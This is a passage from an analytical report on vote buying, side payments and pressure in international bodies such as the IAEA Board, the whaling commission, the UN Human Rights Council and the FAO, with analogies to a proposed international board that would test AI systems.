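The United States had threatened to retaliate if the framework passed. It has not passed, so it is unknown whether the United States would have closed ports or refused visas. Schuler writes in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) that the original framework technically remains available for adoption but looks increasingly unlikely to pass unchanged. Talks resume in April 2027, and Tonga has warned that the new text only postpones the main disputes until then.

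## Payments around technical findings in the IAEA Board and the whaling commission

Governments voting on the shipping framework were free to weigh its cost to them. Members of the IAEA Board and the International Whaling Commission should start from what inspectors or scientists have found, which makes paying for their votes harder to defend. Both bodies have still faced allegations of pressure and vote buying.

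### Nuclear aid for Board members

The IAEA gives aid of its own through its technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, equipment and expert advice in member states, for example to control crop pests or use radioactive materials in medicine. The Board gives final approval to projects, and between 2004 and 2012 the United States supplied a quarter of the programme's main fund. A donor might therefore use the agency to please a Board member, much as the United States may have used the IMF to reward members of the Security Council.

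Getmansky (2017), in *Who gets what from international organizations?*, examined whether Board members receive more of this aid. The accepted manuscript covers 157 member states from 2004 to 2012, with 1,313 observations, each of one country in one year. She used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far each government's preferences were from those of the United States, on a scale from zero (identical) to one (furthest apart). She then estimated each country's chance of receiving any aid and, among those that received some, the amount. She controlled for national income, population, internal conflict and several other differences between countries.

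Board members as a whole were no more likely than other countries to receive aid. But among countries at a distance of 0.75 or more from the United States, a seat raised the chance of receiving aid by about ten percentage points. Among the countries closest to the United States, a seat was associated with a drop of about 70 percentage points. Getmansky suggests that this is because many of them are rich countries with advanced nuclear industries, which often sit on the Board and seldom apply for help.

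Elected members did not receive larger amounts of aid than other recipients. Designated members received more, but only if their preferences were far from those of the United States. A designated member about as far from the United States as South Africa (a distance of 0.75) received an estimated 77 percent more than a similar country without such a seat (95 percent confidence interval 21 to 159 percent). There was no significant effect for a country like Argentina, at a distance of about 0.6.

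The finding about the chance of receiving aid is rather fragile. The effect of a seat is estimated to grow with distance from the United States, but this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. It reaches the 5 percent level when Getmansky leaves out the half of the observations closest to the United States. She regards the two results as similar, but her coefficients imply that a seat begins to help at a distance of about 0.45 in the full sample and about 0.8 in the smaller one. A country like South Africa would benefit according to the first estimate but not the second. The abstract of the published version also states that a seat makes aid more likely, without limiting this to countries that differ from the United States. It applies that limit only to the amount of aid.

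Kuziemko and Werker compared each Security Council member with itself in other years, whereas Getmansky's models mostly compare different countries. Some of the apparent benefit of a seat in Getmansky's results could therefore come from lasting differences between countries that often serve and countries that rarely do. This is a particular problem for designated members, because most never leave the Board, so researchers cannot observe what aid they would receive without a seat.

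The aid is also very small. A typical recipient got about $400,000 a year from the main fund, so a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of receiving it is worth roughly $40,000 a year. Kuziemko and Werker estimated that a developing country on the Security Council gains $16 million in US aid alone. A foreign ministry is unlikely to change its position on Iran for $40,000, though the sum might matter a good deal to a nuclear research institute.

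Getmansky interprets the pattern as aid in exchange for cooperation, since a donor has more reason to pay governments that would not otherwise cooperate. But she did not compare the aid with how members voted, so her study measures only the extra aid associated with a Board seat. Dreher and colleagues made such a comparison for the Security Council. The IAEA Board adopted twelve resolutions on Iran between 2003 and 2012, and its members were divided on them from September 2005.

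Her example of Syria is evidence against vote buying. Syria, at a distance of 0.95, served on the Board in 2005 and 2006. It received between $486,000 and $526,000 a year before and during its term, then $1,296,000 and $838,000 in the next two years from projects approved while it was a member. Yet in February 2006 Syria was one of three members to vote against reporting Iran to the Security Council, so any aid meant to win its support on Iran failed.

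A Board seat might also bring in aid because diplomats who attend meetings learn how to write a successful application, or apply more often. The agency publishes what it gives but not which requests it refuses, so it is impossible to tell from the figures whether the agency was more generous or the country applied more actively. Getmansky replies that countries far from the United States show no sign of avoiding the programme. This reasonably answers the concern that rich allies never apply, but it doesn't establish that a country applies equally often on and off the Board.

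The programme does respond to politics in at least one way. Countries far from the United States were also about ten percentage points more likely to receive aid after they joined the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year on average before 2009, when it signed the protocol and its aid rose to $455,700. Rewarding a country for accepting inspections serves the agency's own purpose, so the reward is hard to call a side payment. In 2006 the agency refused Iran's request for help with a research reactor because of concerns about weapons.

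### India's vote in September 2005

On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with Venezuela opposed and 12 members abstaining. India voted yes, which surprised observers who had expected it to side with Iran or abstain. On 18 July, India and the United States had announced an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, which the US Congress had not yet approved when the Board voted.

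American politicians and officials linked the nuclear agreement to the vote on Iran before the vote took place, and discussed the link afterwards. Rediff, an Indian news site, gives the fullest account. At a hearing on the agreement on 8 September, Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, said India would "pay a heavy price" for disregarding American concerns about Iran. President George W. Bush met the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, in New York on 13 September. Administration officials said they had arranged the meeting, which neither side had originally planned, so that Bush could explain how important the issue was.

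According to the same officials, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns also telephoned the Indian government and made clear that Congress would probably not approve the nuclear agreement if India voted against the United States and the European Union. One official said the argument extended to the whole relationship, which could suffer "across all defense to business."

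The officials objected to the word "pressure". They described their approach as "gentle persuasion" combined with evidence of Iran's violations, and said they had merely passed on the mood in Congress. Warning a government about what somebody else will do is different from threatening it, but the difference hardly helped India, because Lantos was one of the people who would decide on the agreement and the administration could not promise to overrule him. The warning may have been more believable than a threat to cancel the agreement, which the administration wanted to keep.

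India voted for the 2005 resolution finding Iran in non-compliance, even though it publicly disagreed with that finding. The Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), issued the same day, states that the finding was "not justified" because the draft itself recognised "good progress" by Iran in correcting earlier breaches. It also states that it was inaccurate to describe the situation as a threat to international peace.

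India gave two reasons for voting yes. The resolution left the next step to a later meeting, which allowed more time for diplomacy, and it kept the matter within the agency instead of sending it to the Security Council. These are respectable reasons to prefer this text to a harsher one, but they do not explain why India voted yes instead of abstaining. Russia, China and South Africa abstained, and the resolution would have passed with the same concessions if India had joined them.

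India's ambassador in Washington, Ronen Sen, denied that his government had given in. He told Rediff that people were "getting all this completely wrong", and that India had been in constant contact with the European sponsors, who were also looking for a compromise. If India had offered its support during the drafting in return for the softer wording, its yes vote would have been part of an ordinary negotiation over the merits. But Sen had argued for voting with the United States, so he was not a neutral witness.

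Lantos was sure that the pressure had worked. Four days after the vote, he told another hearing that India had intended to vote against the United States but decided that its relationship with Washington mattered more, according to Dawn's *US offer changed India's Iran policy* (2005). He recommended more "quid pro quo diplomacy". His account needs independent support because he was claiming credit for his own warning.

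Stephen Rademaker, who was a US assistant secretary of state at the time of the votes, reportedly said in a talk in New Delhi in February 2007 that he was the first to admit that India's votes against Iran "were coerced". He was referring to the September vote and to a second one in 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The quotation comes from *India's anti-Iran votes were coerced, says former US official*, a post on the blog mparent7777 (2007). The post was copied from Iran's state news agency, which was relaying a report in The Hindu.

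If Rademaker did say it, his position makes the remark more credible. He had taken part in nuclear negotiations with India and had since joined a lobbying firm whose clients included the Indian government, so he had little reason to embarrass it. He may still have used "coerced" loosely. In the same talk he presented closer ties with the United States as in India's own interest, and he said the two votes had paved the way for Congress to approve the nuclear proposal in 2006.

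The evidence that American officials set a condition is much stronger here than in most of the Security Council cases, because they described their message to the press within days. The evidence that the condition changed India's vote is also fairly good. India rejected the finding on the merits, abstention was an easy alternative, and two Americans with knowledge of the matter said the pressure had worked. But India might have voted the same way with no nuclear agreement at stake, if it saw the postponement as a reasonable compromise.

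In September, India had a signed promise of a nuclear agreement that Congress could still refuse. The warnings can therefore be seen partly as a threat of retaliation, since India already had the promise, and partly as an offer of congressional approval in return for its vote. The agreement also had purposes unrelated to Iran, so it would be misleading to treat its entire value as given in exchange for one vote.

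The resolution would have passed without India's vote. Abstentions did not count, so 12 of the 23 votes cast were enough, and if India had voted no, the resolution would still have passed 21 to two. Burns said the United States valued India's support anyway because it was a blow to Iran's attempt to present the dispute as one between developed and developing countries. As with the unanimous Security Council resolutions, the sponsors wanted legitimacy as well as a majority.

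India also risked losses from Iran. According to *India Suborned* (2005), an essay that condemns India's vote, Iran's ambassador announced after the vote that a $21 billion deal to supply India with liquefied natural gas for 25 years was off, but Indian officials soon said they had revived it.

### Four votes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The Board voted on Iran at least four times between June 2025 and September 2026:

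| Date | Main decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Russia, China, Niger |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare its stocks and give inspectors access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger |

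Cakirtekin (2026) took the June 2026 tally from an agency statement, and JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* named the three opponents. Neither report named the ten governments that abstained. The diplomats who described the closed meeting in September also named only the governments that voted no.

Board seats normally change hands at the General Conference in the second half of September, so the same 35 governments should have held seats for the last three votes. Over ten months, yes votes rose from 19 to 23, abstentions fell from 12 to eight, and the same three governments voted no. On net, four governments seem to have moved from abstaining to voting yes.

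No published evidence shows that anyone paid or threatened a Board member over these votes, but that is only weak evidence that nobody did. The American pressure on India in 2005 became known quickly because officials and a congressman wanted to talk about it. People outside the Board don't know which four governments changed position, so they cannot check whether those governments received new aid, loans or arms.

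One simple explanation for the growing majority is Iran's own conduct. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran refused inspectors access to the bombed sites and stopped accounting for its enriched uranium. The agency's report of 1 September 2026 described a "continued refusal to engage", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A government that had abstained in November 2025 to give Iran more time could reasonably have lost patience by September 2026. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and a government might have given that as a reason to keep abstaining.

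The sponsors also had little need to buy support. In September, a tie would have required ten of the 23 governments that voted yes to vote no instead. Iran would have struggled to outbid the four Western sponsors for that many votes. The UN had reimposed sanctions on it in 2025, and it had been at war with the United States for more than six months (Hindustan Times, *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*).

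Russia and China could have offered far more for votes, but they had less reason to, because they could veto any action once the matter reached the Security Council and a loss in Vienna would do them little harm. In a joint statement with Iran, reported by the Arms Control Association, they argued that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The prospect of a veto probably also made it easier to vote yes, since a government could support the report without expecting new sanctions. On an AI board whose findings automatically triggered a halt, a yes vote would have much greater consequences, and the state facing the halt would have a stronger reason to pay for no votes.

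Iran did make a threat two days before the September vote, when it warned that it would retaliate if the resolution passed, according to The Straits Times. Iran had answered earlier resolutions by expanding its nuclear activities or restricting inspectors, JNS noted. With such a threat, a state warns the whole Board, rather than a particular voter, that an unwelcome finding will leave the agency with less evidence next time. A state whose AI systems were under test could make the same threat by warning that it would shut out the board's technical staff.

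The votes had not restored access by the time the Board met in November 2026. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

The 23, three and eight votes in September add up to 34. According to Hindustan Times, the remaining member did not vote because it was behind on its payments to the agency. A state that wanted another vote could offer to pay such a member's debts, which would probably cost much less than persuading an opponent to change sides and might look like ordinary help for a poor country. Arguments about who pays a member's fees go back much further in the whaling commission.

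### Japanese aid and the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 convention that requires it to base them on scientific findings. Each member has one vote. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the yes and no votes, while most other decisions take a simple majority. Any state that accepts the convention and pays its fees can join, even one without a coast.

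Because membership of the whaling commission is open, a country buying votes can recruit new members that will vote with it instead of persuading existing ones. This is not possible on the IAEA Board, which has 35 seats. Countries on both sides of the whaling dispute have encouraged friendly governments to join the commission. Japan, the main supporter of commercial whaling, drew most of the accusations of vote buying because many small Caribbean, Pacific and African states that received its aid joined and then voted with it.

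*Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolšak, 2007) and *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Strand and Tuman, 2012) both found a statistical association between Japanese aid and voting with Japan in the whaling commission. Neither study can observe whether the aid was conditional on votes. Japan is a major donor to fishing industries, and a government that depends on fishing may agree with Japan about using marine resources whether or not it receives aid. The effect of aid is even harder to isolate when a country joins the commission at Japan's invitation, because it has no earlier voting record for comparison.

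Some politicians and officials have publicly linked Japanese aid to support for Japan in the whaling commission. Atherton Martin, Dominica's environment and fisheries minister, resigned in 2000 after his country voted against a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. He said the cabinet had agreed to abstain and blamed Japanese aid for the change. In 2001 Lester Bird, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, said Japanese aid was part of the reason his government supported Japan. The same year Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, described development aid as one of the tools Japan used to win support. Japan's government denied buying votes.

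Bird added that he would support Japan only as long as the whales were not endangered, a condition that depended on the disputed science. In 1982 the commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero. Its Scientific Committee then developed a method for calculating safe catches from estimates of whale numbers, allowing for error. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in principle the next year but never used it, because members could not agree on how to supervise whaling.

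Members that opposed whaling had ethical and political reasons as well as scientific ones, so a government that voted with Japan was not necessarily voting against the evidence. Japan's own use of science was also open to challenge. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled 12 to 4 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic whaling programme were not for purposes of scientific research.

The countries Japan recruited brought it close to controlling the commission's ordinary decisions, but not its catch limits. In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32, with one abstention, to declare that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, 16 more than Japan's side had.

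In 2010 the Sunday Times reported that officials from six member states of the whaling commission were willing to discuss selling their votes to undercover reporters posing as representatives of a wealthy opponent of whaling. Some also described Japanese payments for travel and other expenses. The report suggested that some votes were for sale, but willingness to discuss an offer does not prove that a government would have gone through with it.

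The following year, at its meeting in Jersey, the commission adopted a British proposal requiring members to pay their fees by bank transfer from a government account. Members had been able to pay in cash or by cheque, which made it difficult to tell where the money came from. The new rule makes it harder for another state to pay a member's fees directly, and the transfers leave a record that auditors can check. A donor can still give aid to a government, which can then use it to pay its fees.

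The rule also does not address other ways of influencing a decision. At the same meeting, Japan and its allies walked out to deny the commission the quorum it needed to vote on a South Atlantic sanctuary. No study appears to have measured whether the fee rule changed who joined or how members voted. In 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the following year. The fee rule probably contributed little to that defeat, since Japan had been well short of the three-quarters majority it needed before the rule existed.

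## Chinese development finance and agreement with China in UN votes

Studies of Japanese aid to members of the whaling commission could not tell whether the money changed votes or went to governments that already agreed with Japan. The same problem arises on a larger scale with China, which has become the biggest single creditor of low- and middle-income countries, as Steinwand (2024) notes in *Shifting political influence*. Three explanations could account for a link between its money and other governments' votes:

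- China pays for votes, which would be vote buying.
- China lends to governments that already agree with it.
- Governments that owe China money, or hope to borrow more, avoid offending it although nobody has asked them to. This involves no condition and no threat, so it is neither vote buying nor retaliation.

Most of the evidence comes from the UN General Assembly, where all member states can vote and the records go back to 1946.

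### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of resolutions on which two countries vote the same way. A country that matches China on 60 of 100 resolutions scores 60 percent. The score is easy to check, but it can rise because either country changes how it votes or because the General Assembly votes on different questions. Researchers must also decide how to treat abstentions, which some count as half a match.

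The main alternative is to estimate each country's ideal point, its position on a line that runs from opposition to the US-led international order to support for it. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) did this for 1946 to 2012. In such a model, each resolution has a dividing point on the line, and countries on opposite sides of it tend to vote in opposite ways. The estimates are the positions and dividing points that best fit all the recorded votes. Steinwand puts the United States at 2.71 and China at −1.65 in the Assembly session that ended in 2020.

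The two measures can give different results. Suppose a country stands at −0.5, close to the average for the low-income countries that Steinwand studied. It votes with China on resolutions that divide countries at 0, and with the United States on resolutions that divide them at −1. If the Assembly votes on six resolutions of the first kind and four of the second in one year, the country votes with China 60 percent of the time. If the Assembly votes on eight and two the next year, the rate rises to 80 percent, although the country's position is still −0.5.

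The country's views have not changed, but if China had lent it money between the two sessions, the loan would seem to have bought 20 points of agreement. The estimate of the country's ideal point would correctly stay at −0.5, provided that researchers can tell that the agenda has changed. Bailey and colleagues use the content of resolutions to detect such changes, since a resolution that comes back unchanged gives them a fixed point of comparison.

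An ideal point on a single line may hide that a government sides with China on human rights and with the United States on territorial disputes, because its average position would be somewhere in the middle. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, examined whether describing Assembly votes requires a second line. An ideal point also reflects how a government votes, not what it privately believes, so a bought vote moves the estimate in the same way as a sincere one.

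Both measures are poor at detecting a few bought votes. The Assembly held 99 votes in 2016, so changing two of a country's votes would have raised its agreement with the buyer by only about two percentage points. Wu, Pan and Fu (2015), in *China's Economic Weight on the Scale of Sino-US Confrontation*, dealt with this by looking at votes where China opposed the United States on issues the State Department had classed as important. Bought votes should be easier to detect there than among a hundred mostly routine resolutions.

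### Grants, cheap loans and commercial loans

China does not systematically publish figures on the projects it finances abroad. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a database that the research group AidData compiled from open sources, covering Chinese commitments to Africa from 2000 to 2013. It separates aid from more commercial finance by Western donors' rules, under which aid must be meant mainly for development and have a grant element of at least 25 percent. A $100 million loan with a 25 percent grant element is worth $25 million more to the borrower than one on market terms.

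Separating aid from commercial lending matters because only the cheap part of a loan is a gift. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues expected China to use grants and cheap loans to win political favours, and to make commercial loans where it could earn a return. They found that China's foreign policy interests mainly explained which countries received aid, while its economic interests better explained where the commercial money went.

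These results concern how China chooses recipients, not whether the recipients then change their votes. They support the second explanation, particularly for aid. Steinwand cites research showing that African countries received more Chinese finance after they switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. A researcher who found that such countries voted with China and received its money could easily mistake the effects of their new foreign policy for the effects of the money.

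Räss, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached*, studied how Chinese finance affects recipients' votes in the UN General Assembly. They focused on commercial finance, which makes up most of what China provides, and found that it led recipients to align more closely with China. The effect was strong in democracies and absent in autocracies.

China seems to lend commercial finance mainly for profit, so these loans are somewhat less likely to be a reward for past agreement. A change in foreign policy could still explain the result, as it could for some of the American aid and loans to Security Council members. A change in votes also does not show that China asked for it.

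The difference between democracies and autocracies is also hard to explain. Elected governments may gain more from a new road or power station before an election. But many autocracies already vote with China, so they have less room to move closer, and that alone could make the effect weaker among them.

Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024), in *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, were more sceptical about loans, finding that lending had limited influence on how African countries voted and that trade and investment mattered more. They calculated a yearly score for how often these countries voted with China from 2000 to 2020 and compared it with the countries' debts to China. Because China may choose to lend to friendly countries, they used two-stage least squares, which first predicts lending from something that should not affect votes directly,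 then checks whether the predicted lending is related to votes.

The two results could both be true. Räss and colleagues studied new finance, while Durif and colleagues studied debt in Africa alone and used a score based on matching votes, which is more affected by changes in the agenda. A government may also vote with China to get a new project and lose interest in doing so once it has the money.

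### Borrowers that stop paying

In 26 low-income countries between 1990 and 2020, Steinwand found no sign that governments voted with China more when they owed it more, or that this link was stronger when they could not pay. Both would be expected if debt by itself made governments cautious. He compared what each country owed China with what it owed the main development banks and the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments. Among countries with no overdue debt, he found no statistically significant link between owing relatively more to China and voting closer to it.

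Countries with heavy debts to China moved towards Western positions when they fell behind on their payments. Steinwand's estimates allow for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. For a country that owed China about 73 percent of this debt, an extra $69 million in overdue payments went with a shift of 0.31 in its ideal point, about seven percent of the distance from China to the United States in 2020.

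Steinwand explains this by arguing that a government in default learns that China seldom writes off debt, so it needs the International Monetary Fund and Western creditors, and votes accordingly. China has made emergency loans to some large borrowers, including Pakistan and Argentina, but he argues that most governments cannot count on one. If he is right, a creditor gets its influence from money it might still lend and very little from money it has already lent.

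A few countries with unusually heavy Chinese debts may drive the result, since the average on Steinwand's zero-to-one scale of dependence on China was only 0.04. The sample also excludes Sri Lanka, one of the best-known defaulters, because its income per person was slightly too high. Steinwand also ran a version that used changes in US interest rates and the dollar to predict debt crises, since these should be unrelated to a borrower's friendship with China. The result was in the same direction, but with less statistical certainty.

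The move towards the West does not show that Western creditors asked for votes either. A finance minister who expects to need a rescue loan may prefer not to annoy the lenders' governments beforehand. The same caution could also explain Chinese influence, but it would depend on a government's hopes for the next loan, which are much harder to measure than its debts.

### American aid as a yardstick

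Researchers have studied American aid and Assembly votes for much longer, but the results are still inconclusive. According to Steinwand's summary of the literature, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele found in 2008 that countries receiving American budget aid, which a government can spend largely as it likes, voted more with the United States. They found no comparable pattern for other Western donors. Unlike budget aid, China's commercial loans usually pay for particular projects and have to be repaid.

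If both findings are right, the United States gets agreement in return for aid that is close to a gift, while China gets it in return for loans on nearly ordinary terms. This would be surprising if the two countries were simply buying votes. It would make more sense if Chinese projects brought benefits beyond the loan terms, such as contracts or the prospect of more projects.

More recent studies of Western aid conflict on what donors reward. In *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, Kamanga (2025) found that Western donors' aid commitments to 93 developing countries were significantly related to how those countries voted relative to the United States. The size and make-up of their delegations to the Assembly also mattered. Luongo (2024) treats failing to respond in the Assembly as an easy way to show distance from a donor, and found that more aid followed. A government might therefore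 gain by agreeing with a donor or by appearing to still need persuading.

Competition between China and the United States makes the effect of either country's money on votes harder to measure. In *Contesting Influence*, Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro found that the United States increases its aid commitments in response to Chinese financing. Suppose a Chinese loan moves a country's votes ten points toward China, and the American aid that follows moves them eight points back. A researcher who looked only at the loan would find an effect of two points and might conclude that the money hardly mattered, even though the country had received money from both governments and both had influenced its votes.

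### The refusal to debate Xinjiang

Average agreement with China in the General Assembly is weak evidence of how states vote when a finding threatens China itself. The UN's human rights office published such a finding on 31 August 2022. Its report on the treatment of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China, concluded that there might have been crimes against humanity.

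The United States and its allies then asked the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected member states, to discuss the report. The draft decision, *Debate on the situation of human rights* (2022), would not have endorsed the report or opened an investigation. Millard (2022) writes that the sponsors saw a discussion as a bare minimum and hoped enough governments would allow one onto the agenda. The Council rejected the draft on 6 October, after what he calls intense lobbying by Beijing. It was only the second motion to fail in the Council's 16 years, according to Swissinfo's *UN body rejects debate on China's human rights record* (2022).

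The official roll call in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 21 Texts and Rejects One Draft Decision* (2022) shows that 17 of the Council's 47 members voted for the draft decision, 19 voted against it, including China, and 11 abstained. The draft decision would still have failed by one vote if China had been unable to vote on its own case.

Other votes in the same session help to show how unusual this one was:

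| Question | Yes | No | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate the Xinjiang report | 17 | 19 | 11 | Rejected |
| Collect more evidence of abuses in Sri Lanka | 20 | 7 | 20 | Adopted |
| Appoint an investigator on Russia | 17 | 6 | 24 | Adopted |
| China's first amendment on Afghanistan | 10 | 22 | 13 | Rejected |

The text on Russia passed with 17 yes votes, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The motion to debate Xinjiang also received 17 yes votes, but it failed because 19 members voted no. Abstentions did not count, so China needed its supporters to vote openly against the debate. If three of the 19 had abstained, the motion would have passed by 17 to 16.

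Only part of the result comes from governments that oppose almost any resolution that singles out a country. Of the 18 governments that voted with China on Xinjiang, six also voted no on Sri Lanka the same day. The other 12 abstained on Sri Lanka, although that resolution went much further than the proposed debate on Xinjiang. They were Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Namibia, Nepal, Qatar, Senegal, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates.

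General loyalty to China does not explain it well either. The next day, China proposed amendments to a resolution on Afghanistan. Ten of the same 18 governments abstained on the first amendment, six supported China, and Bolivia and Cuba have no vote listed, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022). Many of these governments were evidently willing to do more for China when its own conduct was at issue. An ideal point based on hundreds of votes would largely hide this difference.

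### Money and the 47 votes

RFE/RL's *West Rebuked In UN Rights Council Vote* (2022) reported a belief that many developing countries had avoided defying Beijing for fear of losing Chinese investment. Members' economic ties fit this only loosely:

| Members | Economic position | Vote on Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Has received emergency loans from China | No |
| Argentina | Has received emergency loans from China | Abstained |
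| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Rich states that do not need Chinese aid | No |
| Honduras, Marshall Islands, Paraguay | Recognised Taiwan at the time, so had little Chinese finance to lose | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea | Traded more with China than with any other country | Yes |
| Somalia | Among the poorest members | Yes |

The three governments that recognised Taiwan are the best evidence for the financial explanation, because they had the least to lose and all voted yes. But they also had a political quarrel with Beijing, which could explain their votes on its own. Japan and South Korea had a lot of trade at risk, but they are rich allies of the United States. A proper test would need data on each member's debts, expected projects and earlier votes, and even then 47 votes on one question could not separate all the possible causes.

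Religion was a poor predictor of the votes. The Wire (2022) drew attention to the 17 Council members that belong to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mainly Muslim states. In the roll call, 12 of them voted against debating the treatment of a Muslim minority, four abstained, and only Somalia voted in favour.

China gave other governments a reason to side with it that was unrelated to loans. Shortly before the vote on whether to debate abuses in Xinjiang, its ambassador, Chen Xu, warned that "tomorrow any other developing country could be targeted", according to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022). A government with its own abuses to hide might vote no to discourage such debates, or in the hope that China would protect it later. If the two governments had agreed beforehand to exchange the vote for later protection, that would be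 vote trading.

Indonesia's ambassador, Febrian Ruddyard, said that the Council should build an environment that encourages countries to meet their human rights obligations, Radio Free Asia reported. Bolivia's ambassador called the motion "political manipulation" intended to put China on the agenda so that others could keep attacking it, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. India abstained without explaining why. Ukraine also abstained but asked the next day to be recorded as voting yes, according to CIVICUS Lens' *China*. With Ukraine's vote, the motion would still have failed, 18 to 19.

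In a joint statement published by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, *Despite States' failure, Uyghurs and rights groups won't give up efforts* (2022), Uyghur organisations accused China of using economic pressure and threats before the vote. They had strong reasons to suspect it, but no government has confirmed an offer or a threat, and no account has appeared like those American officials gave of India's vote in 2005. The case for deliberate Chinese influence therefore rests mainly on the pattern of votes. A government that was merely cautious could have abstained, as 12 of China's supporters did on Sri Lanka. Their no votes suggest that China persuaded them to go further, but do not show whether it used money, promises of protection or argument.

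The vote on Xinjiang, like the motion to postpone the shipping framework, gave governments a position that was easy to defend. Indonesia and Bolivia could object to the procedure and the sponsors' motives without claiming that the report was wrong. On an AI board, State A could similarly ask its supporters to keep the staff's test results off the agenda.

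## Inducements in elections of agency heads and Council members

Long before governments vote on a finding, a state that fears it will be unwelcome can try to influence who leads the staff that write the report, or which governments hold Council seats when the report arrives.

### Why a buyer might start with the appointment

Suppose State A expects the AI board to vote on four of its systems during one Director General's term. Buying five members' votes on each system at $20 million per vote would cost $400 million. Getting a friendly candidate elected Director General might take eight votes at the same price, or $160 million. The second plan is cheaper if the new Director General spares State A from having to buy votes on at least two of the four systems.

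A Director General could keep governments from receiving a clear result without falsifying anything, for instance by postponing a test, choosing an easier one or emphasising the uncertainty in the results. Governments would then have little reason to vote for a halt.

Blocking a strict candidate may take fewer votes than blocking a finding. The IAEA Board needs a two-thirds majority to appoint a Director General, so if all 35 members vote, 12 can defeat a candidate, while defeating a finding takes 18. In MIRI's proposed council of 15, six members could defeat a candidate. The 12 could not keep the post empty forever, but they could hold out for a candidate they preferred.

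The main drawback for the buyer is that it can't be sure what it is getting. A Director General may prove independent once in office, and staff who disagree with a softened report can resign or leak it. State A would also have to pay before knowing whether any of its systems would come close to the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that the nationality of an agency's head matters. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Great Power Competition in the Multilateral System* that since a Chinese official took charge of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the agency has emphasised projects that fit China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. But an agency head usually has more freedom to choose projects than to decide what a measurement shows.

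### The 2019 election at the Food and Agriculture Organization

Qu Dongyu was China's vice minister of agriculture when FAO's members elected him by secret ballot to head the agency in June 2019. Both China and the United States treated the contest as important. Lynch and Gramer (2019), in *Outfoxed and Outgunned*, report that Kevin Moley, the State Department official in charge of relations with the UN, told American diplomats in mid-January to do everything in their power to thwart Beijing's ambitions and called the FAO election an early test.

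The best-known allegation is that China cancelled some of Cameroon's debt in return for the withdrawal of Cameroon's candidate, Médi Moungui. Strictly speaking, such a deal would not be vote buying, because the payment would be for a withdrawal and not for a vote. It would still be a side payment meant to decide the election. The known events run as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | A Chinese state bank stops paying out loans to Cameroon, which is behind on its repayments |
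| 16 January 2019 | Cameroon's economy minister proposes a repayment plan |
| 18 January | A senior Chinese official, Yang Jiechi, meets President Paul Biya and cancels some debt |
| 4 March | FAO lists Moungui among five candidates |
| Later in March | Moungui withdraws |
| 23 June | Qu wins |
| July | The Chinese bank reschedules 18 of Cameroon's loans |

China cancelled much less debt than early reports claimed. According to CNN (2019), China issued no press release, and the deal became public only through a Chinese news report, which put it at 3 trillion CFA francs ($5.2 billion), more than Cameroon was thought to owe. StopBlaBlaCam, a Cameroonian fact-checking site, found that China had cancelled only interest-free loans due by the end of 2018. These totaled 45 billion francs, or about $78 million at the same exchange rate.

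China had forgiven similar Cameroonian debts before, when no FAO post was at stake. The Synergia Foundation lists write-offs of $34 million in 2001, $32 million in 2007 and $30 million in 2010. AidData notes that the 2007 write-off was part of a wider effort to cancel interest-free loans to heavily indebted African countries. In September 2018, at a summit in Beijing that Biya attended, President Xi Jinping promised to cancel poorer African countries' interest-free loans due by the end of that year. Cameroon would therefore probably have received this relief even without a candidate at FAO.

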